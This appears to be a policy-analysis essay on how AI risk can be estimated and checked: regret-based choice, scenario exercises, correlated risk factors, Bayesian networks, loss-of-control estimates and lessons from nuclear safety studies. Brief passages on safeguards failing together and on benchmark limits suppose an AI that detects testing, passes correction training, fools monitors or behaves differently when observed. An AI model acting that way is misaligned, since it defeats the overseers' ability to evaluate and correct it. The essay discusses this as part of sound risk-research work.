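Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the danger turned out to be small. *AI as Normal Technology* calls these "no regret" policies. They include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting, and help for software developers who want to use AI to defend their products. Together they provide what the essay calls resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working.

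In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. They argue that restricting AI models delays attackers by only a few months, because openly available models catch up. They accept that restrictions could help in the short run, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience.

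Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals do depend on how dangerous AI is. They recommend promoting competition, including through openly released models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thought superintelligence was likely would probably not adopt this policy at all, so judging it still involves arguing about probabilities.

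### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments can also test their plans against several futures without saying which is most likely. Britain's Government Office for Science did this in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of scenarios from 2023.

For the first set, officials and more than 70 experts chose five factors that were important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a sixth factor and rewrites all five scenarios.

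| Scenario | AI in 2030 | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic benefit |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Widespread misuse, with defences falling behind |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Checking that countries follow shared safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Mass job losses, with profits going overseas |
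| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with hidden goals control critical services |

A department then asks where a plan would fail in each future. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), officials should also decide what to measure so they can tell which future is approaching. They can work backwards too, listing the steps that would lead to a future they want.

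The scenarios leave out likelihoods on purpose, but deciding which of the 32 combinations were implausible still required rough judgements of likelihood. Such judgements also entered the dispute over climate scenarios.

The foreword to the 2026 report says that departments have used the earlier scenarios to test policies, but it names no policy that changed as a result, so the exercise's effect is hard to judge. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a clearer case from a smaller exercise. While writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for this did not exist. The group added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and gave verification a higher priority in its real policy work. It did not need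 a probability to spot the gap, though the example shows only that the exercise changed the think tank's own thinking.

The size of the risk can matter even inside a scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior US officials. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need, which fits the sceptics' list well. But their other recommendations depended on whether they thought AI made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely.

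### Choosing by regret

Five scenarios cannot cover every way a plan might fail. Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, tests plans against far more scenarios. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, then look for the conditions in which each plan does badly. Planners can then change the plan or watch for signs of those conditions. Analysts have used the method to help a water agency plan for climate change.

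*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends this approach for AI. If a policy needs an agreed forecast, people either argue about the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much. They may find it easier to agree on what they would do if a particular event happened. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file their planned responses to a set of scenarios, so that the organisers could spot gaps in those plans before a crisis.

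One way to compare policies across possible futures is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy available in the future that occurs. The figures below are invented net benefits, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 80 | −60 | 40 | 85 |
| Stronger defences | 70 | 60 | −25 | 35 | 50 |
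| Strict licensing | 0 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

Light rules have the best average, but in a take-off they lose 60 while licensing gains 25, so their regret is 85. Stronger defences are not the best policy in any of the three futures, but their regret is never more than 50. Someone who wanted to minimise the largest regret would choose stronger defences.

Another rule, max-min, picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. Here that is licensing, which never loses money but gives up 100 if progress is slow. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes this rule as often too conservative.

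Regret also has problems. The average in the table treats the three futures as equally likely, which is itself a probability judgement. If the first two futures stay equally likely and the chance of take-off varies, light rules have the best average when that chance is below about 42%, stronger defences when it is between about 42% and 52%, and licensing when it is above about 52%. An official who chooses stronger defences to limit regret is therefore acting, perhaps without meaning to, much like someone who thinks take-off has roughly even odds.

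The result can also change when someone adds an option that nobody will choose. Suppose a fourth policy, a ban on AI development, would bring −100, −50 and 100. Its average is the worst of the four, but its result for take-off is the best. The largest regret from stronger defences rises to 125, while that from licensing stays at 100, so minimising regret now favours licensing. A person who wanted licensing could therefore get it by proposing a ban, which makes minimising regret no safer from manipulation than a probability model.

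In practice, users of robust decision-making often look for a policy that does acceptably in as many futures as possible. If any loss up to 30 is acceptable, both stronger defences and licensing pass in all three futures, but if no loss is acceptable, only licensing does. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, consider several versions of this rule and use ideas from decision theory and voting theory to choose between them. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, but elected politicians can at least answer that question.

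An analysis can also combine probabilities with regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected values for uncertain quantities within each of 100 climate-economy models, but does not guess which model is right. It compares policies by their largest regret across the models and finds that this favours faster cuts in emissions.

The LessWrong post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* (2026) proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures for think tanks to test their plans against. Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. The post also warns that think tanks sharing one model could all make the same mistake. The climate researchers could build their 100 models from published work, but anyone trying this for AI would first have to write equations for how a policy changes what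 companies, attackers and governments do, and each equation would need numbers.

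## Whether interactions between risk drivers can be measured

People who build risk models and people who distrust such models disagree first about whether anyone can measure how risk drivers affect one another. These interactions can change an estimate more than any single input does.

Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of the time. Now suppose that all five depend on one capability of the attacker's AI, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if the capability is high and 10% if it is low. Every step still succeeds half the time on average, but the attack's chance of success is now:

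½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

That is over nine times as high, and data on each step by itself could not reveal the difference. As in an event tree, each chance in the product has to allow for the earlier successes:

| Step | Chance, given success so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 90% |

Once the first step has worked, the capability is probably high, so the others will probably work too.

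Some real attacks seem to have this structure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign, uncovered by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. When one AI does nearly every step, its ability affects the chance of success at each of those steps.

### What the cyber models capture

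In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues account for dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. This captures all of the dependence if the expert takes success at one step to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. An expert who thinks only about the previous step will miss some of it. In the example, that expert would give every step after the first an 82% chance, and the attack's chance of success would come out at 22.6% instead of 29.5%.

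The experts also give separate estimates for each level of benchmark performance. If a benchmark showed exactly whether the capability was high or low, the steps would be independent at each level, and multiplying their probabilities would be correct. A less certain benchmark helps less. Suppose a good score means an 80% chance that the capability is high. Each step then succeeds 74% of the time, and multiplying gives 22%, but the true figure is 47%. The uncertainty could easily be that large when a hacking benchmark is used to estimate skill at negotiating ransoms.

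Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the links between that person's opinions, but not links between events, because the simulation still draws each factor separately from that expert's answers. Suppose an expert thinks that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are each equally likely to be half or double some central value. If the simulation draws them separately, all four are double only 1 time in 16. If a single unknown drives them all, such as how useful AI is to criminals, all four are double half the time, and the expected loss is more than three times as high.

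Murray and colleagues deliberately leave out other links. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different route, because these would complicate the model. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model cannot represent a clumsy break-in that makes later detection more likely. The models also omit how profits attract criminals and how defenders adapt. The researchers left out defenders' reactions partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will.

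### When each side reacts

In the invented ransomware example, AI raised the yearly loss from $10 million to $41.6 million. Suppose the number of attackers grows by 2% for every 10% rise in the loss, because much of what victims lose goes to the criminals. The new attackers increase the loss, which attracts more attackers, and the total settles at about $60 million. Now suppose that only defenders react, and an attack's chance of success falls by 2% for every 10% rise in the loss. The total then settles at about $32 million. If both sides react, the two effects almost cancel out, and a model that leaves out both gives nearly the right answer by coincidence.

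An analyst could try to estimate these two rates from history, for example by checking whether gangs multiplied after ransoms rose. But the records are poor, and attackers' methods change along with their numbers. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a gang that was once known for both stealing and locking its victims' files but increasingly only steals them. Their ransomware model treats locking the files as a necessary step with a 20% chance of failure, so the model doesn't fit a gang that skips that step.

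Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss how models could include such reactions. They think including them is technically feasible but would add many parameters and a lot of uncertainty. One alternative is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Another is to keep the models static and replace them often, though participants doubted that the field has enough money and people to do this.

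### Copulas and the cost of extra numbers

An analyst who knows the distribution of each factor can use a copula to add dependence between them. Touzet and colleagues describe a copula as a function that separates the distributions of individual factors from the way they move together. The analyst replaces each value with its rank in its own distribution, so a value at the 95th percentile becomes 0.95, and the copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks.

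Suppose two safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks. The Gaussian copula, which uses the bell curve, needs one more number, a correlation. For positive correlations it gives:

| Correlation | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

The choice of copula matters most for rare events. With a correlation of 0.5, when one of these safeguards fails, the other fails 32% of the time. If each failed against only 1 attack in 1,000, that figure would fall to about 5% under the Gaussian copula. Under other copulas, the link stays strong however rare the failures are. There will seldom be enough data on rare failures to show which copula is right.

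Copulas also don't identify causes. Two safeguards might fail together because both rely on the same flawed training data, or because an automatic filter fails and overloads the human reviewers behind it. Both cases could have the same copula but need different fixes.

The number of links grows much faster than the number of factors. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. SaferAI's human experts already had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. Asking them how each pair of their ten factors was linked, at each of five levels of AI capability, would have added 225 questions. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, acknowledge that most current models assume parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified.

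Including the links can still make an estimate worse. If the true correlation between the two safeguards is 0.2, both fail 1.7% of the time. An analyst who ignores the correlation gets 1%, while one who includes it but wrongly guesses 0.8 gets 5.6%, which is much further off. Leaving a link out is sometimes better, but an analyst who does so should at least calculate how much the estimate would change if the link were strong.

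### A network with defences in it

In their threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, as SaferAI does, but include defences in it. They aim to replace a yes-or-no capability threshold with the probability that AI has made some risk intolerable. Their sample threshold covers AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them. They illustrate it with phishing, which they break down into variables such as how realistic messages are, how well attackers choose targets, how much of the work is automated and how well countermeasures perform.

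Each variable that depends on others needs a table of probabilities. Here is a tiny one with invented figures:

| AI writes convincing messages | Company has good filters | Chance that a phishing campaign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 40% |

AI adds 3 percentage points to a campaign's chance of success against good filters and 30 against poor ones, so no single figure describes its effect. If there is an 80% chance that AI writes convincing messages and half of companies have good filters, 19.2% of campaigns succeed. If 90% of companies have good filters, 7.4% succeed. The network can also be used to infer conditions from outcomes. When half of companies have good filters, a campaign that succeeded has an 89% chance of having met poor ones.

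Experiments could fill in some of these rows. Jackson and colleagues cite one in which a fully automated phishing system got 54% of its targets to click, about as many as human experts did and far more than the 12% for traditional phishing. Counts of observed phishing attacks are harder to use. They rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but they don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

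The tables soon become unmanageable as influences are added. If a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with four states each, its table has 64 rows. With five such influences it has 1,024 rows, and each row needs three numbers (the fourth follows because all four add up to 100%). No panel of experts will supply 3,072 estimates for one variable. Modellers can shrink a table by assuming that each influence acts separately, but that removes interactions like the one between AI and filters.

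A standard Bayesian network also forbids loops, so no chain of arrows can lead back to where it started. More phishing might lead companies to buy better filters, which would reduce phishing, but the network can't show this directly. The usual solution is to copy each variable for each period, so that phishing in 2026 can affect filters in 2027, which affect phishing in 2027. Ten variables over five years become 50, and someone has to estimate how strongly each year affects the next. The network can therefore represent defences fairly easily, but it has much the same difficulty as SaferAI's models in representing defenders who adapt.

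### Six steps to a loss of control

Loss of control, in which an AI escapes human direction, is the hardest case. There are no past catastrophes to learn from, and a single weakness might defeat several safeguards at once. The best-known estimate is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

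| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a tempting one that does | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
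| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to about 10%.

Each probability in the calculation is conditional on the earlier steps, so the steps don't have to be independent. But whoever supplies the numbers has to work out the dependence in their head. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth steps have chances of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, they have chances of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, as in the table. Someone who entered those averages without adjusting for the earlier steps would get 5%, when the correct answer is 11%.

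Some evidence suggests that people's answers to the steps, when combined, don't match their overall view. For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist who writes as Froolow asked 42 people about similar steps, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but their direct estimates averaged 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. A gap in this direction could arise if respondents forgot that the steps depend on one another, or if they were counting routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. The author also admits that some of the questions were ambiguous.

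### Can uncertainty make the risk smaller?

The essay argues that the 18.7% is misleading because it ignores how much the answers varied. It reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk.

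The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that.

This usefully describes the shape of the uncertainty, but it doesn't make the risk 1.6%. If each simulated result is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary average, which is still close to 18.7%. The essay's result also depends on how the question is framed. If safety required six things to go right, the same calculation would make safety look unlikely, so the risk would seem to rise with uncertainty.

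The choice of average matters even more when people's answers are correlated across steps. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and the answers for each are split evenly between 90% and 30%. If a simulation mixes different people's answers, the ordinary mean of the results is 4.7%. If the same people are pessimistic about every step and the simulation keeps each person's answers together, the mean is 26.6%. The geometric mean is 2% in both cases, because it depends only on the distribution of answers at each step, not on how they are correlated across steps.

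The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For instance, if people first built AGI by copying a human brain, that could also make it easier to align. As a check, the author merged some closely related steps, which left the geometric mean largely unchanged. This is weak reassurance, because multiplying each person's answers to two steps before the simulation leaves the geometric mean the same however closely the answers are linked.

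SaferAI avoids this problem by sampling one expert at a time, but this would still not show whether the events themselves share a cause.

### Safeguards that fail together

A bow-tie diagram puts a feared event in the center, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. A model published in June 2026 uses this method for loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. For each of six threats, it multiplies the chance of the threat by the chance that every preventive barrier on its path fails. For deception, the barriers are training an AI to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and alignment techniques that still work on very capable systems. The model gives deception a 20% chance and the barriers failure chances of 60%, 50% and 45%, so its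 estimate for loss of control through this path is 20% × 60% × 50% × 45%, or 2.7%.

The last column below is a new calculation from the model's inputs. It assumes that whatever defeats the most reliable barrier on a path also defeats the others.

| Threat | Chance before barriers | Path total, barriers independent | Path total, barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
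| Power-seeking | 18% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Deception | 20% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Locked-in values | 12% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Disabled off-switches | 14% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Misuse | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Sum | | about 12% | about 38% |

Correction training and monitoring could fail from a common cause, because an AI that could tell when people were testing it might pass the training and also fool the monitors. Engineers have long had to allow for common causes, such as a flood that knocks out two pumps at once, but an AI, unlike a flood, might deliberately try to defeat the second safeguard.

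Overlap between the threats would lower the total instead. Self-improvement, power-seeking and deception could all be parts of one disaster, but the model adds them up as if they were separate. If the barriers were independent and the six paths overlapped completely, the total would be 2.7%, the same as the largest path. The same inputs can therefore give totals from about 3% to 38%, depending on the assumptions about dependence.

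The published result, from a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs, has a median of 12.8% and a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The range is so narrow largely because the simulation draws each input separately, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. If all the inputs moved up and down together, the same distributions would give a 90% range of about 6% to 23%. In the model's own sensitivity test, moving just the six threat probabilities together changed the result to 8.2% or 17.9%. The researchers say that they assumed independent barriers and may have underestimated the effect of correlated failures. They also had to infer many of the failure rates from sources that did not report them.

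The damage estimate has a more basic problem. The model's expected severity of 1.85, on a scale from 1 to 10, has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the six consequences add up to about 14, which is off the scale. The 1.85 therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the remaining barriers would limit the harm after a loss of control.

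Developers could measure some of this dependence. If an AI makes 1,000 attempts against two safeguards and beats each one 10% of the time, about 10 attempts should beat both, provided the safeguards are independent. If 60 do, the safeguards share a weakness. However, tests with today's models might miss a common weakness that a more capable AI would find.

### Putting numbers on "compounding" and "cascading"

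Novelli and colleagues brought the climate researchers' labels for interactions into AI regulation without a way to calculate their size. For compounding, it is at least clear what a measurement would require, which is harm with neither driver, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose a court tests software that predicts reoffending and counts the serious errors that judges fail to catch in 1,000 cases:

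| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | 10 | 30 |
| Opaque model | 15 | 60 |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are 10 errors with neither poor data nor opacity, and 60 with both. Poor data alone adds 20 errors and opacity alone adds 5, so there would be 35 errors with both if they did not interact. The other 25 are the compounding effect. A court could run this experiment on old cases.

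Risk models can produce a similar figure without any measurement. In the invented ransomware example, AI's effects on the four factors add $19 million to the yearly loss when calculated separately and summed, but $31.6 million when combined. The extra $12.6 million comes entirely from the decision to multiply the factors. It looks like compounding, but it would appear even if nobody had checked whether the factors affect one another.

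SaferAI has made a rough attempt to quantify a cascade, in which one risk triggers another. In one of its nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware. Murray and colleagues estimated how likely the stolen passwords were to lead to a successful attack and how much it would cost. They modelled the theft in detail but this last step much more roughly, and they left out every use of the passwords except ransomware. They suggest feeding the scenario's results into their full ransomware model.

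Engineers have made more progress in modelling physical cascades. The threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues cites a Bayesian network that models how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can spread to others, and suggests that similar methods could help with autonomous AI agents. Plant engineers can measure the distance between two tanks and the heat a fire would give off. The equivalent for AI agents would be how often one agent's mistake causes another to fail. Researchers could measure this in a test environment, but the rate might be quite different once companies connected the agents to real customers and suppliers.

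For cyberattacks, analysts may not have to measure the links one by one. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI can attempt a whole attack. If a model completes a five-step attack in 30 runs out of 100, that 30% success rate already includes the effect of every dependence between the steps, so analysts don't need to model the dependence separately with a copula. The figure holds only for that network and its defences, and it doesn't measure how many criminals would try the attack once they heard that it worked.

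## Whether estimates of AI risk can be checked

An estimate that leaves out an interaction can be wrong by a factor of ten, and the people who made it may never find out. An insurer who misjudges the risk of house fires soon learns of the mistake from claims, but the worst AI harms have not happened so far, so there are no losses to compare with the estimates. Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty fifty years ago, but their estimates can now be compared with a long record of accidents.

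### The Reactor Safety Study

In the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to show that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates from that period. One put the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 per year of operation, and the other put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish them.

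In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to produce a better estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. His Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) employed nearly 60 experts and was the first to combine fault trees with event trees. Rasmussen had expected to confirm the common belief that the odds of a meltdown were one in a million. The 1974 draft instead gave odds of about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the large pipe and vessel failures that regulators had planned for.

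The final version came out in 1975 with a summary that compared reactors favourably with other dangers. According to the press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain ones.

In 1978, a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the ranges around them were much too narrow. It found that the data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but said there was no way to measure whether they were.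 By contrast, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over as regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stated that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). But it kept the method and supported its wider use wherever the data were good enough.

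Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. The study had warned about this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

Three Mile Island confirmed the study's account of how accidents happen, but it did much less to settle whether the estimate of 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year was right. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's rate would have given a 3% chance of at least one meltdown, while a rate of 1 in 2,000 would have given 22%. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck.

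### Predicted and actual accidents

The world's reactors have run for more than 15,000 reactor-years, and three accidents at commercial plants have badly damaged a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the record can be counted as three accidents or five damaged cores. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that risk models for individual plants typically give core-damage rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The table shows how surprising the record would be if every reactor had one of those rates and accidents were independent.

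| Rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | Less than 0.0001% |

The lower rate is plainly wrong as a historical average. The higher one remains plausible if Fukushima counts as one event, but looks doubtful if it counts as three. Counting it once seems fairer for this test, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, is less cautious and concludes that the record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions.

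Smaller nuclear accidents provide more data. Sornette and colleagues compared 99 of them with the loss curves from the 1970s and found that accidents costing over $1 billion had been about a hundred times more frequent than the curves implied. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) extended the list to 174 accidents, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage. A check of a loss model against the record in 2010, the year before Fukushima, would therefore have left out more than half of the eventual losses.

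Risk modellers reply that critics expect the models to do something they were never built for. Many of the models cover only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation, so they exclude tsunamis. This is a fair defence of the engineers, but anyone who took the result as the total risk would still be mistaken.

Near misses can also be used to check risk estimates. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant that melted down, the same tsunami flooded the site, but one of four external power lines survived and the operators kept control. An analyst can estimate how likely each near miss was to end in a meltdown, add up these chances, and divide by the years of operation to estimate the meltdown rate. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) did this for American reactors. The estimated rate fell about a hundredfold after Three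 Mile Island, and recent values agree with those from the plants' own models.

So the models' risk estimates may be about right for today's American plants but too low for the world's reactors over their whole history. This check is not fully independent of the models, because the chance assigned to each near miss also comes from a risk model. Near misses can also expose gaps in the models. The regulator's models did not include 30% of the significant near misses in the US between 2000 and 2010.

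### What the AI workshop found

Reactors change slowly enough for this kind of comparison to be informative, although some experts argue that the repairs after every accident make the old record obsolete. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months. In their paper on the workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe checking and updating as among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Researchers can compare a forecast of catastrophe with outcomes only if the catastrophe happens, which the forecast is meant to help prevent.

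Workshop participants also worried that most models include only a few of the many possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. The models are therefore better suited to finding the most important routes to harm than to showing that a system is safe.

An incomplete total is a reliable lower bound only if the parts it includes are not overestimated, and that would have to be checked too. Suppose AI-enabled crime costs $10 billion a year and a model covers half of it. If the model's estimate for that half is three times too high, its total is $15 billion, which is more than the true cost of all AI-enabled crime.

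A second problem is that benchmarks do not provide the data that risk models require. Their designers want repeatable tests that compare AI systems fairly, usually under simple conditions, whereas a risk model has to estimate what happens when a particular criminal attacks a company that is defending itself. Developers may also train their systems for the test, and an AI may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Experts then have to use their judgement to get from benchmark results to real-world risk, so their estimates include some of the uncertainty that better tests could have removed. Participants saw cyber ranges as a partial improvement.

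The baseline for measuring AI's effect, the losses that would have occurred without it, is also becoming harder to estimate. Suppose yearly ransomware losses were $10 million before criminals used AI and are $30 million now. AI added $5 million if losses would otherwise have risen to $25 million because more companies had put valuable data online, but $25 million if better defences would have cut losses to $5 million. The recorded loss is the same in both cases, so comparing it with the earlier figure doesn't show how much AI added. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, there will be fewer attacks without it to use as a comparison.

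Jackson and colleagues think that estimates of uplift may eventually have to come entirely from trials with recruited participants. Such trials can measure how much AI helps someone complete a step, but not how many people would have turned to crime without AI.

Using language models as experts also poses a problem because they are closely related to the systems being assessed. A model's answers depend on its training data, and a more capable model might skew them. SaferAI tested whether models agree with human experts, but agreement is only partly reassuring because human experts disagree with one another and nobody knows which of them are right.

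### Partial checks

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the invented ransomware example, varying the number of attackers from 120 to 180 gives a yearly loss of $33 million to $50 million. Varying the chance of success from 4% to 20% gives a wider range, $16 million to $79 million, so an analyst with a limited budget should study the chance of success first. The workshop participants also suggested checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers.

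These checks can identify fragile results but not missing scenarios, because changing a model's inputs never adds a scenario that its builders left out. A model's results can also be very stable but wrong, as the narrow range in the loss-of-control model showed.

Testing one part of a model against an experiment is more informative. For example, researchers could run a randomised trial, like the one on laboratory work, to check an estimate of how much AI helps novices break into a network. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of testing promising and neglected. They also recommend recording the evidence behind each assumption, so that researchers review the affected assumptions when a new kind of attack or a much stronger AI appears.

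Another approach is to build several models (an ensemble) and compare them. Suppose three models estimate yearly ransomware losses at $40 million, $300 million and $900 million. These estimates are too far apart to set a precise limit. But if better backups prevent more damage than better email filters in all three models, that conclusion doesn't depend on which model is right. If one model reverses the order, analysts know where to look for the assumption that changes the ranking. The participants broadly agreed that the field should expect to need several models, partly because different questions call for different designs.

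Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Weather models can be tested every day, but AI risk models have almost no track record, so for now their weights would be equal or a matter of opinion. Agreement between AI risk models would also be weaker evidence if the teams shared data or methods, as with climate models.

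### Testing the cyberattack models

SaferAI's cyberattack models should be the easiest to check, because cybercrime is frequent. Soon after the study, top scores on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks it used, were approaching the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the top Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025, while the median forecaster surveyed had expected 62%. Top scores on the other benchmark, BountyBench, were much further from the maximum when SaferAI used it.

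A benchmark can't distinguish between two AIs that both solve every task, even if one is more capable. SaferAI's highest estimates are for an AI that solves every task, so its risk models don't cover anything more capable. AI could still become more useful to criminals after reaching a perfect score.

Data on software flaws might offer a way to test estimates of AI risk. Clubic, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

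The share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4% as the total rose from fewer than 50,000 to 100,000, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from under 700 to 1,400. A reader could cite the constant share as grounds for optimism, or take the higher count as proof that the models were right about rising risk.

The number of recorded software flaws can't be used to check SaferAI's models, which predict the numbers of attackers, attempts and successes, and the losses in dollars. That number depends on how hard people look for flaws, and many of the people looking want to fix them. Attackers might use one flaw against three companies and another against 30,000. Some of the flaws found in 2026 may be exploited later, or may already have been exploited without anyone noticing. Several of SaferAI's scenarios, such as fraud by email and theft with bought passwords, don't require a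 software flaw.

Loss figures for all of 2026 will not be available until 2027, and even good figures would only weakly test a single scenario. For ransomware against small companies, any loss between $30 million and $1.7 billion a year falls within SaferAI's ranges for both the AI of October 2025 and an AI that solves every benchmark task.

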